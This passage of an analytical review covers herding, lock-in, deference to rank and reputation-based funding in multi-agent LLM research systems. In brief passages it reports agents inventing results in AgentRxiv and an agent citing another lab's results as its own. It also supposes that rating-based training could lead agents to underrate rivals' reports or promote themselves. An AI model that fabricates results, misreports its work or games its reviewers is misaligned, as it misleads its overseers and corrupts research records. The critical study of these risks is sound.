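Shared preference doesn't rule out influence. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss a topic and write a research proposal together. They ran 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics and compared the proposals across sessions. Most groups ran on DeepSeek-V3.

When agents wrote down their ideas before seeing anyone else's, the discussion started with more variety than under the standard format. Splitting agents into random subgroups preserved more disagreement later on. Since the model was the same, these differences seem to come from how the agents communicated. Larger groups added little variety. The Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

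The agents' roles also affected diversity. Groups of junior researchers had a Vendi score of 8.08, while groups of experts from different fields had 4.65. But the role descriptions also changed each agent's prompt, so this gap doesn't measure influence alone. Groups led by a senior expert and groups with no roles had low diversity.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure of the interaction, not the model, is the main cause of convergence. This is too strong given their own results with GPT-5.1, whose proposals were similar from the start and stayed in the same narrow region under every structure they tried.

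### Lock-in within one agent

An agent working alone can also get stuck on an early choice. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model calls, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results and rejected both.

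One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration across three methods. It got some positive results with the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches and dismissed them all within 14 hours, often after small tests that could not have settled the question. It spent the rest of the project on a paper arguing that the approach could not work. Both agents received repeated negative AI reviews and responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

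A hundred copies of such an agent might all give up on the same ambitious idea after the same weak test. Their papers would look like the result of a cascade, even though each agent had been misled by its own early results.

The evidence for this kind of lock-in is limited. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have encouraged them to settle for a negative result. The researchers disagree among themselves about whether to call the problem lock-in, poor judgement or a lack of creativity. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, but that agent spent most of its budget trying different hypotheses instead of committing to one early, and had too little left to test one properly.

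Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, found large differences in how often models tried something new on a narrower task. Six models each made 100 attempts to improve a small language model's training program. GPT-5.5 changed a new variable or combination of variables in only 22 per cent of its attempts, compared with 48 per cent for Kimi K3. GPT-5.5 once worked on the same variable or combination 13 times in a row. Models that explored more also tended to improve the program more (a correlation of 0.79), but with six models and one run each, this could be chance. New directions may also have led to larger improvements because many came early, when improvements were easier to find.

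Agents can also drift towards familiar topics during a project. Artiles and colleagues had an automated system develop ten of Claude's ideas into reports. Only two of the ideas centred on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, but eight of the reports did.

### When authors and judges have the same taste

A judge that shares the authors' preferences can narrow a tournament's pool even if no author copies another, as in the earlier example of hypotheses that name a specific protein. The speed of narrowing depends on how strong the judge's preference is.

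Suppose a pool contains familiar and unusual ideas of equal quality, and a share $f$ of them is familiar. The system pairs ideas at random, keeps each winner and adds one new idea of the same kind as the winner. If the judge picks the familiar idea in a share $p$ of the mixed pairs, the familiar share in the next round is

$$f' = f^2 + 2f(1-f)p.$$

The first term covers pairs where both ideas are familiar, and the second covers mixed pairs. With $f = 0.6$ and $p = 0.6$, the familiar share rises to 65 per cent after one round and 81 per cent after five. With a neutral judge ($p = 0.5$), the share stays at 60 per cent on average.

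Adding newly generated ideas slows convergence a great deal. If half of each new pool comes from a generator whose ideas are 60 per cent familiar, the share of familiar ideas in the pool levels off at about 65 per cent. The risk of convergence is greatest in a system that mostly refines its winning ideas.

The evidence is stronger for some parts of this argument than for others:

1. **The authors produce a narrow pool.** Tang and Yang's isolated runs and Claude's 300 separate answers both support this, though the size of the gap with people is uncertain.
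2. **The judges prefer familiar ideas.** The ICLR ranking in *From Replication to Redesign* favoured familiar topics, and Zampa found a similar pattern among AI-written economics papers that a weakness in the papers could also explain. Jiang and colleagues found that AI judges agreed less with people about answers of similar quality. That leaves more room for a judge's own taste, but any correlation tends to fall when the items are nearly equal.
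3. **The judges prefer the same ideas that the authors produce most often.** This is the least tested step. Alemohammad and colleagues found that models from different companies tend to favour the same papers when citing, which makes it plausible. A direct test would check whether a judge favours the ideas its own model generates most often, among ideas that human experts rate as equally good.
4. **New ideas resemble the winners.** Co-Scientist's Evolution agent works this way by design, and Tang and Yang's agents stayed close to the papers they started from.

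No published experiment seems to have tested the whole loop. Tang and Yang's version of Co-Scientist included a tournament, and its ideas scored slightly higher on breadth than those from a single prompt (0.563 against 0.546). This is some evidence against strong narrowing, but the system could also search the literature, which the single prompt could not. Each run returned only one final idea, so the result doesn't show how the pool of ideas changed during a run.

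To test the loop, researchers could start several tournaments from the same pool of ideas and hide all ratings from the agents that write new ones. The judge would run on the writers' model in some tournaments and on a different model in others, and the rest would pick winners at random. The random group is necessary because keeping only a few ideas removes some variety by chance. If the pool narrowed faster with the writers' model as judge than with random winners, the judge's preferences would be the cause. If switching the judge to a different model slowed the narrowing, that would suggest that preferences shared by the writers and the judge were adding to it.

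## Do AI agents defer to those ranked above them?

Agents that work in isolation have nobody to defer to. But agents in ASCollab can look up one another's records, and ClawdLab formally ranks a principal investigator above the other agents.

Rank could affect how agents behave in several ways. An agent can defer to a label, for example when its instructions say that its partner is the senior expert. It can infer competence from a record, and give more weight to a partner whose earlier work was good. It can also act to raise or protect its own rank. Each of these needs separate evidence, because an agent could defer to labels and consider records without trying to improve its own rank.

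### Expectation states theory

Sociologists developed expectation states theory to explain why leaders soon emerge in groups of equals. According to the theory, people form beliefs about who is likely to be competent, and those believed to be more competent gain more influence. They base these beliefs on cues such as job titles, education and gender, even when these have nothing to do with the task. People who are expected to do well get more chances to speak and a more favourable hearing, which appears to confirm the expectation.

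Joseph Berger and two colleagues tested the theory in 1972 with pairs of enlisted Air Force personnel. They led each person to believe the partner had a different military rank. Each person judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white, saw the partner's answer, and then gave a final answer. People deferred more to a partner they believed to be an officer, although military rank is unrelated to skill at judging rectangles.

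### A senior expert and a junior trainee

Barkett adapted this design for language models in a master's thesis at Columbia University. Two agents read the same film review and separately rated its sentiment from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). They then learned each other's titles and credentials and saw both ratings, and each gave a final rating. Barkett counted an agent as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's by more than 0.01.

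Each pair of agents was either two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, or one copy paired with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. Each of the six conditions had about 500 trials according to the results, but 50 according to the methods chapter.

| Agents A and B | Titles | A deferred | B deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano and a copy | A senior, B junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
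| GPT-4.1 nano and a copy | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | A senior, B junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | A junior, B senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |

Both copies of the model had the same ability and faced the same disagreements, so the 35-point gap between the junior and the senior must come from what Barkett told them about their roles.

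But those roles were close to instructions to defer. The prompts named one agent "senior expert and team leader" and the other "junior trainee", and stated whose judgement took precedence. In a pilot that gave only credentials and expertise, the gap was 6 points and could have been chance. Barkett concludes that the models were mostly following instructions rather than responding to social cues, as Berger's participants did. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agents defer to a title alone.

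### Did capability outweigh the title?

Barkett concludes that capability mattered more than status when one model was stronger than the other. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, deferred in 74 to 78 per cent of trials whatever its title. When it was the senior and the stronger model was the junior, each deferred about 75 per cent of the time. Barkett suggests that the models had some implicit sense of which was more capable, and that a false title could not override it.

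The table offers little evidence that agents defer to the more capable partner. If they did, GPT-3.5 Turbo should have deferred more than GPT-4.1 nano when neither had a title, but their rates were almost the same. The agents also had little way of knowing who was more capable, because the prompts didn't name the partner's model and each agent saw only one number from its partner.

A simpler explanation for the high rates is that different models disagree more often than copies of the same model do. An agent can't move towards a partner that gave the same rating, yet Barkett's measure includes those trials. If every agent gives way in 80 per cent of disagreements, two copies that disagree in 55 per cent of trials would each have a deference rate of 44 per cent, and two different models that disagree in 95 per cent would each have a rate of 76 per cent. These figures are close to the ones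 in the table, even though all the agents in the example are equally willing to defer.

GPT-3.5 Turbo may also have been bad at following the instructions about rank. The study did not include two copies of it with different titles, which would have helped to test this.

The senior title had a strong effect on GPT-4.1 nano in both kinds of pair. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as its junior, it changed its position in only 37 per cent of trials. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its position in 78 per cent, so the two must have disagreed at least that often, and GPT-4.1 nano held its position in more than half of the disagreements. This could be the more worrying side of rank for a research system, because a "senior" agent might ignore a correct objection from a "junior" one.

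The size of the effect in science is hard to predict. Both models are small and old by current standards, and a limit of ten tokens per rating left them almost no room to reason. They saw no arguments from their partners, whereas a research agent can often read another agent's evidence or rerun its code. The last prompt encouraged every agent to consider its partner's view, which probably raised all the rates. Barkett notes that the models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of Berger's experiment. The film reviews came with positive or negative labels, but the study doesn't report whether deference made the ratings more accurate.

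### Judging a partner by its record

Deferring to a good record can be sensible. Suppose two agents answer a yes-or-no question independently and disagree. One has been right 70 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. The chance that the better agent is right this time is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63.$$

The agent with the weaker track record should change its answer, and the stronger one should keep its own. If both agents know both records, a title adds no information about competence. An agent that infers competence should therefore respond to a change in its partner's record even if the title stays the same, but not to a change in title alone.

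No published experiment seems to have varied the two separately. *Who Pays for Open Review?* provides the closest evidence. In it, AI reviewers gave a small bonus to authors described as having a high reputation, but the reviewers had only that description and no record they could check. Chupilkin showed that agents respond to random popularity counts, but those counts were for papers and gave the agents no information about who had written them.

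### A shifting hierarchy on a shared canvas

In an exploratory study, *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, Auber (2026) gave agents a visible record of one another's performance. Between 9 and 25 agents drew a picture together for about an hour. Each controlled a square of 20 by 20 pixels and could see the whole canvas, and nobody told them what the picture should look like.

Auber changed the rules in four stages. At first the agents had no constraints, and they drew elaborate, separate images. Next, they had to copy a neighbour if they couldn't describe the whole picture within a word limit, and the drawings began to converge. In the third stage, Auber asked them to make the picture surprisingly simple to describe given how complex it was to produce, like a recognisable face. In the last stage, the system also scored how well each agent predicted the effect of its own actions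 on the picture. It ranked the agents by their average scores and showed everyone the ranking, and agents could choose to follow the best predictors.

Some agents then began to lead while others copied them. Auber calls this a proto-hierarchy because it kept changing. An agent might lead while one pattern spread, then lose its place when a new pattern appeared elsewhere. Auber also says a lead could sustain itself, because when others copy an agent, the picture becomes more like that agent's work. This makes the picture easier for the agent to predict, which improves its score.

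Auber asks whether the scores, the ranking and the follow mechanism created the hierarchy instead of revealing it. As evidence against this, Auber notes that some agents were already copied more than others in the second version, before scores were visible. But agents in that version were instructed to copy their neighbours, and some may have had more neighbours than others. If nine agents sat in a three-by-three grid and each copied a random neighbour, counting diagonals, the agent in the centre would be copied about four times as often as one in a corner. Auber acknowledges that the study didn't control for position on the canvas, order in the prompt or the wording of the prompts.

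Auber has also not yet run the last version with the scores hidden. All the agents, including the one that did the scoring, ran on the same language model, so some may have seemed good at predicting because they shared its habits. The study illustrates how a visible ranking and copying could reinforce each other, but it doesn't establish that agents judged one another's competence. It gives even less support to Auber's suggestion that interaction unavoidably produces such hierarchies.

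### Karma and attention on Moltbook

Moltbook is much larger, though little of its activity is science. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts from its first 40 days. An author's karma was the best predictor of whether a post would get a response. Agents with more than 1,000 karma got a response to 95.8 per cent of their posts, while 45.8 per cent of all posts received neither a comment nor an upvote.

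The link between authors' karma and the response to their posts could reflect deference to their record, but it is partly circular. Karma comes from votes, so authors whose posts get a strong response will end up with more of it even if nobody looks at their karma. To test for deference, researchers would need to give randomly chosen accounts extra karma and see whether their later posts did better.

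Karma was also a poor measure of contribution. Its correlation with an account's total posts and comments was 0.05, and the account with the most karma, about 235,000, had four posts. Karma's correlation with follower counts was 0.001, compared with 0.43 in an earlier study of a different sample. When a few accounts hold most of the karma, these correlations depend heavily on which accounts are in the sample.

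Moltbook agents did much of their voting and commenting because they were instructed to. By default, an agent fetches a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and works through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored advice to upvote good posts until upvoting became a step on the checklist. Among posts that received comments, the median wait for the first comment was 55 seconds. Votes and comments produced this way are weak evidence of what agents respect.

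In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026), the top tenth of agents received almost half of all incoming interactions. The agents that receive most of the attention can still change from day to day. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) ranked agents daily with PageRank, which gives more weight to a comment from an agent that itself attracts attention, and found that the top agents kept changing.

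Li and colleagues also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 got any comments, and only one got valid recommendations, which were inconsistent with each other. This is weak evidence that the agents had no shared view of who mattered, since most posts on Moltbook get no comments. The data end on 8 February 2026, less than two weeks after the site opened, so a stable elite could have formed later.

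None of this shows who deferred to whom. Price and colleagues note that Moltbook publishes the number of votes but not who cast them, so researchers can't check whether low-ranked agents voted for high-ranked ones, or whether voters had seen an author's karma.

### Do agents try to gain standing?

If agents wanted votes, they might write more posts like the ones that had done well. Li and colleagues tested this by dividing each agent's posts into successive blocks, for example of ten. Within each block, they compared the 30 per cent of posts with the highest scores to the 30 per cent with the lowest, then checked which group the next block resembled more. Their measure was

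$$NP = \Delta_{\text{bottom}} - \Delta_{\text{top}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change in distance from that group of posts. A positive value means that the agent moved towards its successful posts or away from its unsuccessful ones. The results centred on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. More than half of all Moltbook posts get no upvotes, however, so many agents had little feedback to learn from.

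Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, analysed a month of data on 148,000 agents and reached the opposite conclusion. They report that agents, especially those with high karma, posted more after their most upvoted post. Among the agents with the most karma, about 60 per cent of posts came after the most upvoted one, compared with about 35 per cent among agents in the middle of the karma ranking.

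Chance could produce much of this pattern. If an agent writes $n$ posts and its most successful one falls at a random point, the expected share of posts after it is $(n-1)/(2n)$. That is 33 per cent for an agent with three posts, 45 per cent for one with ten, and close to 50 per cent for one with hundreds. Low-karma agents would therefore have a lower share if they posted less. Early posts also had longer to collect votes, which would tend to put the most successful post near the start and push the share above 50 per cent.

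Feng and colleagues also found that 71 per cent of the agents they tested moved further from their stated persona after their most successful post. But in a separate analysis, agents also drifted from their personas over time, whether or not they had just had a success. Automated token-trading posts, which made up 57 per cent of the data set, may have added to the drift. Without a comparison to agents that had no such success, the change can't be attributed to upvotes.

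The controlled studies provide even less evidence about whether agents seek standing. Barkett's agents met once and had no rank to gain or lose. Auber reports that no agent campaigned for leadership, but the agents were drawing pixels, which gave them few ways to do so. So there is good evidence that some agents obey labels, only suggestive evidence that they infer competence from a track record, and no convincing evidence that they seek standing.

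### Holding a rank without defending it

An agent can have a high rank without knowing it. If ASCollab erased one agent's memory after every round and never showed it its own profile, the others could still find its record in the registry and seek it out because of its rank. The agent wouldn't know it had a rank to defend, and it wouldn't notice if it fell to the bottom.

To defend its rank, an agent would need some information about that rank and which actions affect it, as well as a goal or learned tendency that favours a higher rank. Persistent memory could provide the information. An agent that remembers ten rounds of reviews could learn which kinds of report its reviewers prefer, or which agents tend to criticise it. Memory alone doesn't give it a reason to use this knowledge to raise its rank. Studies of Moltbook don't settle what effect memory has, partly because they describe the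 agents' memory differently. Li and colleagues list the agents as having memory, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say they have none that lasts between sessions.

An operator can give an agent a goal in one sentence, such as "maximise your h-index". Moltbook's agents followed their checklist closely, so adding a step to it might be enough to make them pursue karma. Their apparent ambition would then come from the operator's instructions.

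Training on ratings could have a similar effect without any such instruction. It makes behaviour that earns high ratings more common, even if every run starts without memory. Suppose one agent in a hundred praises its own track record in its reports, and this raises its rating by 5 per cent. If the developer creates each new generation by copying agents in proportion to their ratings, the ratio of self-promoters to the rest grows by 5 per cent each time. Self-promoters would make up half the population after about 94 generations, although no agent planned to gain status.

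Worse, agents that review their competitors could learn to score them too low. ASCollab accepts the top half of each round's reports, so an agent can improve its own chances by underrating a rival's report. There is no sign that its agents did this, but training them to get more of their own reports accepted would reward it.

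## What happens when reputation decides who gets computing time?

In ASCollab, a good record can bring an agent collaborators and citations, but every agent has the same computing allowance in each round. Some newer designs also use an agent's record to decide how much computing time or money it receives. Reputation then has a stronger effect, because an agent that loses a grant can't run the experiment that might have improved its record.

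### Two equal labs

Suppose labs A and B are equally good and start with one success each. A funder awards grants one at a time, and each grant produces one success. A lab's chance of getting the next grant is its share of all the successes so far. Each lab has a one in two chance of getting the first grant. If A gets it, A has two of the three successes and a two in three chance of getting the next one.

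A wins the first two grants with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. B does so with the same probability, and in the remaining third of cases they win one each. The pattern continues for any number of grants $n$:

$$P(A \text{ wins } k \text{ of } n) = \binom{n}{k}\,\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!} = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The fraction in the middle is the probability of any one sequence in which A wins $k$ times, and the binomial coefficient counts those sequences. Every total from 0 to $n$ is equally likely, so A's long-run share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. There is an even chance that one lab ends up with over three quarters of the grants. If the funder tossed a fair coin for each of 100 grants, the chance of this would be less than one in a million.

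The split also becomes stable, because each new success is a smaller part of the total. After a few hundred grants, an observer would see one lab consistently winning more and might well conclude that it was better. Most of the imbalance comes from the first few grants, when the records are short. If both labs started with ten successes, the chance that one of them would end up with over three quarters of the grants would be only about 2 per cent.

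The better lab eventually gets ahead, but it can take a very long time. Suppose lab A's grants succeed 60 per cent of the time and lab B's 50 per cent. After 1,000 grants allocated by track record, B would still have more successes in about one case in four. If the funder gave each lab 500 grants instead, A would be ahead more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Funding by track record makes an early mistake hard to discover, because the lab that fell behind gets few chances to show that it is better.

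Actual designs usually have a weaker link between record and resources. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of AI agents, multiplies an agent's pay by

$$\psi = 1 + \alpha\,\frac{\rho - 500}{1000},$$

where $\rho$ is a reputation score from 0 to 1,000. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the agents with the lowest score earn 25 per cent less than the standard rate and those with the highest earn 25 per cent more. Higher earnings also give access to more valuable work, which can raise reputation again. A larger $\alpha$ gives agents more reason to protect their reputation but makes incomes more unequal.

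*ADEMA* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) converts a scientist agent's reputation into a quota of tokens, the units of text a language model processes, so agents with better records can contribute more. The quota has upper and lower limits. Zhou and Chan did not test the quota separately. Their closest experiment compared two runs that allowed the system to replace weak agents and two that did not. The final scores were 8.40 and 8.36, a difference that means little with so few runs.

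### Research City

Asaria and colleagues built Research City, the most developed system of this kind for science, to organise a large population of research agents. Its persistent principal investigators belong to labs, each with a short mandate, and they differ in role and tolerance for risk. "Mavericks" propose risky work, "followers" extend directions that already show results, and "skeptics" try to replicate or refute other labs' findings.

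All the labs draw on one pool of credit, measured in dollars of computing time. A human, called the mayor, decides how large the pool is but doesn't assign research tasks. Credit reaches the labs in four steps:

1. The mayor issues a call with a brief, a budget and a time horizon, and chooses which labs receive it.
2. Every principal investigator in those labs either writes a proposal or declines, with a written argument against doing the work.
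3. Three judges score each proposal independently. One asks whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether it is a bet worth taking.
4. The highest-ranked proposals receive grants within the call's budget, and any unspent credit returns to the pool.

A principal investigator who wins a grant directs a group of about a hundred agents to do the work, which is how a few hundred principal investigators can account for some ten thousand researchers. Skeptics compete for credit like everyone else and never exchange messages with the researchers whose work they check.

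Reputation in Research City comes from project success, and the designers can choose whether the judges see it. If the judges see it, the design adds a lottery for proposals near the funding line. Asaria and colleagues predict that the Matthew effect, in which early success compounds, will appear as soon as reputation affects funding. They haven't measured this yet, and they don't report whether the judges saw reputations in the first rounds. Researchers could use Research City to test the two-lab problem, but it doesn't yet provide evidence about it.

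The early results show that the funding process works at a basic level. Labs submitted about 150 proposals over several calls, and a few tens of them became projects. No human had to act between the opening of a call and the first project reports.

The method and value judges' average scores for the same proposals were within a point of each other on a 100-point scale, while the boldness judge's average was about twelve points lower. Either bold proposals were scarce or the boldness judge was too harsh. If the system averages the three scores, a constant gap of twelve points wouldn't change which proposals win. A judge has more influence over the ranking when its scores vary more than the other judges' scores, which the average gap doesn't measure.

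### Why did the labs converge on one technique?

The mayor's first direction was to improve the pretraining of language models, the long initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, but the call didn't specify a technique. After reading the literature, the labs proposed to study growth, a technique that enlarges a small, already trained model so that the bigger one doesn't have to learn everything anew. Most of the city's later work was on growth.

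This could be herding, but there are at least two other explanations. Labs whose agents run on the same model and read the same literature might have chosen growth independently. The mayor may also have narrowed the work. Each later call responded to the labs' papers and became more specific as the research did. Asaria and colleagues point out that this specificity came from the labs. But the mayor still decided which of the labs' questions to fund, and a lab that answers a call about growth may be doing so just to get the funding.

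When the mayor issued an open call with no direction, labs also proposed topics unrelated to growth. This suggests that they could still move to other topics and that the calls caused at least some of the narrowing. The share of growth proposals in the first round, before the labs could read one another's papers, would help to separate the explanations. If it was already high, that would suggest the labs shared a preference for growth. If it started low and rose after the first papers appeared, that would suggest the labs were influenced by those papers or by the later calls. Rerunning the second round with the original broad call could show which.

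The labs tested one another's results, whereas agents in an informational cascade would simply have accepted them. One of the first labs had found a small gain from growth, but its paper left open whether the computing used to train the small model should count against the budget. A lab that had not taken part in the early work then proposed to rebuild the whole training pipeline and count that computing. It reported an advantage more than twice as large as the earlier one. The grown model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 17 per cent lower than that of the same model trained from scratch. The lab estimated that growth reached this quality with about 30 per cent less computing.

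The rebuilt pipeline used newly prepared text, and its baseline was very different from the earlier lab's, so the two gains are hard to compare. The lab ran each version three times, and random variation between runs was far smaller than the gain, but repeating a run wouldn't reveal a mistake that affected all of them. Several other labs tested the same claim without exchanging messages and did not all agree. The mayor has opened another call to settle the question. Nobody outside the project has reviewed the papers yet.

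In a different incident, an agent in one funded project listed the jobs running on the shared computing system, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work, and cited its results. Research City kept the labs' identities separate, but the labs all used the same infrastructure. If reputation had affected funding, an error like this could have given the wrong lab both the credit and a better chance at the next grant. In the two-lab example, moving a single early success from A to B would leave A with nothing, and A would never receive another grant.

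### Sixteen agents with and without a network

Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared Research City with other ways of organising agents, but they cite ASCollab as a small precedent. Its connected agents produced more varied findings than the isolated ones, and an expert rated their best work as more novel and of higher quality. Liu and colleagues gave both groups the same computing budget and allowed each agent up to 40 steps per research session, such as searching the literature or running code. The isolated agents could still use their own past work.

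The expert rated novelty on a scale from 1, for work already in the literature, to 5, for a substantial new contribution. The quality scale ran from claims that contradicted strong evidence to highly plausible, well-supported ones. Liu and colleagues measured diversity by which genes the findings involved and how similar their abstracts were.

Part of the gap in quality and novelty may come from how the findings were selected. The researchers had to remove duplicates to give the expert 25 different findings from the isolated agents, which probably meant going further down the ranking. The connected agents produced 25 different leads without filtering, which is still an advantage, but it doesn't show that their typical finding was better.

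The experiment also provides little evidence about reputation in particular, because no version of it removed only the agents' records. Reports that agents wrote with collaborators scored higher, even though reviewers didn't know who wrote them. This could be because the collaborators gave useful advice or because better agents collaborated more. A cleaner test would keep the archive and the descriptions of expertise but shuffle the acceptance and citation counts among the agents. If the findings were just as good with shuffled counts, the true counts would have added nothing.

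### Track records in a simulated funding system

*Science Utopia?* went further and let track records affect funding, although its agents only simulate researchers. In the main funding test, each researcher began with 100 units of money. A year of research cost 10 units and a grant was worth 20. Researchers who ran out of money left the system. The agents that judged grant applications considered each proposal's potential, its fit with the programme and the applicant's record of accepted and rejected papers.

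To look for cumulative advantage, the simulation's designers compared applicants who narrowly won a grant in their first year of applying with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should have been about equally good. Over the next three years, the winners received an estimated 1.5 units less than the losers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 14.5 units less to 11.5 more. The data are hard to reconcile with an average advantage of a whole extra grant, but are consistent with half of one.

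This is weaker evidence against the Matthew effect than it may seem:

- Every applicant near the cutoff applied again, and none of them left during the three years. The test couldn't pick up an advantage that comes from surviving while others run out of money.
- The track record consisted of papers, so a single grant may have changed it very little. The test measured the effect of an early grant, which may be smaller than the effect of a strong reputation.
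- The researchers didn't run experiments. They chose existing papers to submit, and extra money mainly kept them active and paid for resubmissions. Real computing time can also buy a larger or better experiment, so an early grant could matter more.

Resources still became much more unequal. In three larger simulations, each with 5,000 researchers, the Gini coefficient for funding resources rose from about 0.04 to 0.36 over ten years, and about half of the researchers left. But chance can produce a lot of inequality without any compounding. If everyone had a one in five chance of a grant each year, whatever their record, the Gini coefficient for the number of grants would be about 0.35 after ten years. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they are close enough that a rising Gini coefficient alone doesn't prove a Matthew effect.

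The Gini also misses people who receive nothing if it covers only those who won something. In a separate set of simulations, the number of grants either grew with demand or stayed fixed. With fixed funding, the share of researchers who never won a grant rose from 22 to 37 per cent, while the Gini among the winners rose only from 0.36 to 0.39. For a population of research agents, the number that get no computing time may be more informative than the inequality among those that get some.

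The simulation also suggests that this kind of funding system can work against agents that explore. Researchers with different strategies started with equal money and reputation. Those who moved into distant topics had 29.8 per cent of their papers accepted, compared with 39.2 per cent for those who stayed close to familiar ones. By the tenth year, 41 per cent of the explorers were still active, compared with about 53 per cent of the others. The explorers were also less likely to produce a highly cited paper, so giving them less money may have been reasonable. But populations made up mostly of explorers had less variety over the decade than populations of more cautious explorers, because so many explorers dropped out.

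### Paying for results afterwards

A funder who pays in advance has to predict which agents will do good work, and their track records are an obvious guide. Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026), in *MACC*, propose rewarding agents after they submit results. Agents from different organisations would work on the same data and post their models, settings and scores on a shared board. When one agent reproduced another's result under the same conditions, both would receive a reward.

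This gives the original agent a reason to document its work properly and others a reason to check it. An unknown agent with a good result could also earn as much as a famous one. But agents would need enough computing time to produce a result before they earned any reward. If they could spend their rewards on more computing, early winners could try more ideas and win more rewards, so their advantage could compound even if nobody looked at reputations.

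Rewarding reproductions also creates new ways to cheat. Oyama and colleagues warn that agents could submit large numbers of invented results, or that an author and a reproducer could collude. Even honest agents would have a reason to choose results that take few resources to reproduce, which may not be the ones that most need checking. *MACC* is a proposal without experiments, so it is unclear how serious these problems would be. The reward rule could be adjusted automatically as data came in.

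### Reputation and cooperation

Some of the hope for reputation among AI agents comes from an older experiment unrelated to research. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), groups of twelve agents played a donor game. In each round, one agent in a pair could give up some of its resources, and its partner received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so a donor could benefit only if others later rewarded its generosity.

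Donors saw how much their partner had given in its last turn as a donor, how much the recipient of that gift had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. After twelve rounds, the six agents with the most resources survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice. This continued for ten generations.

Of three models, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became reliably more cooperative on average. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement, and GPT-4o agents became less cooperative. Claude succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of 50 to 54 per cent of its resources, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. With only five runs, this could be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that small early differences can decide where a group ends up.

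When donors could see only one step back instead of three, cooperation increased less among Claude agents, and the modest gains among Gemini agents disappeared. This suggests the extra information helped, although the study didn't test a version with no record at all. All three models are now old. A later study, *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), examines whether public gossip can support cooperation among self-interested agents in the same kind of game.

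The donor game is much stronger evidence for using reputation to discourage selfish behaviour, such as refusing to share data, than for using it to allocate research money. An agent in the game could choose to be more generous in the next round, and because the game showed only recent behaviour, the agent could recover quickly from a bad record. A grant committee, however, is trying to identify ability and usually looks at a whole career.

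### When is a track record useful?

Screening proposals by reputation can save review effort, which matters more when human experts have to read them. A small call in Research City drew close to a hundred proposals, because writing one takes an agent very little effort. If three judges scored every proposal, they would produce about 300 scores. A funder could cut this number by reading only proposals from agents with good records, but the saving would be small because reviews in Research City also take little effort compared with experiments.

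Rewarding reliability is a better reason to use an agent's track record. Some agents in AgentRxiv invented results, and an agent with that habit can still write a proposal that looks excellent. A judge couldn't detect the habit from the proposal, but could from a history of failed replications.

Track records are better at distinguishing agents whose true success rates are far apart. If two agents with true success rates of 60 and 50 per cent complete five projects each, the better agent will have more successes only about half the time, and the worse one will be ahead 26 per cent of the time. If the true rates are 90 and 30 per cent, the better agent will be ahead 97 per cent of the time. A short record can therefore identify a very unreliable agent but is a poor way to rank good ones.

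When many agents are copies of one model, luck may account for most of the early differences between their records, because their underlying abilities are the same. Persistent agents can develop different abilities as they build up knowledge of a subject, and their records then become more informative. But if a funder gives more projects to the early winners, those agents also get more chances to learn, and a lead that began with luck can become a real difference in skill. The funder's choice would then look correct, even though another agent could have done just as well with the same opportunities.

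A funder can reduce the influence of luck by giving less weight to short records. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) proposes this for a system that divides new measurements among agents. If an agent has $s$ successes in $n$ trials on one experimental campaign and an average success rate of $\bar{p}$ on others, its estimated success rate is

$$\mu = \frac{s + \lambda\bar{p}}{n + \lambda}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much weight the other campaigns get. With $\lambda = 4$ and $\bar{p} = 0.5$, an agent that succeeds in both of its first two trials has an estimate of 67 per cent instead of 100. But the proposal also allows a quota of zero, which gives an agent no new measurements in that round. Better estimates don't remove the problem of the two labs if the agents at the bottom can't produce new evidence.

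The funder also has to decide what counts as a success. In Research City, a proposal to test a claim can win credit whether or not the claim is true, so a lab loses no money by getting a negative result. Asaria and colleagues leave open whether a well-executed negative result should improve a researcher's reputation. If only positive findings counted, a skeptic who correctly refuted ten claims would have no successes on record and, once reputation affected funding, would struggle to get computing time to check an eleventh.

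## Which design choices limit herding and entrenched rank?

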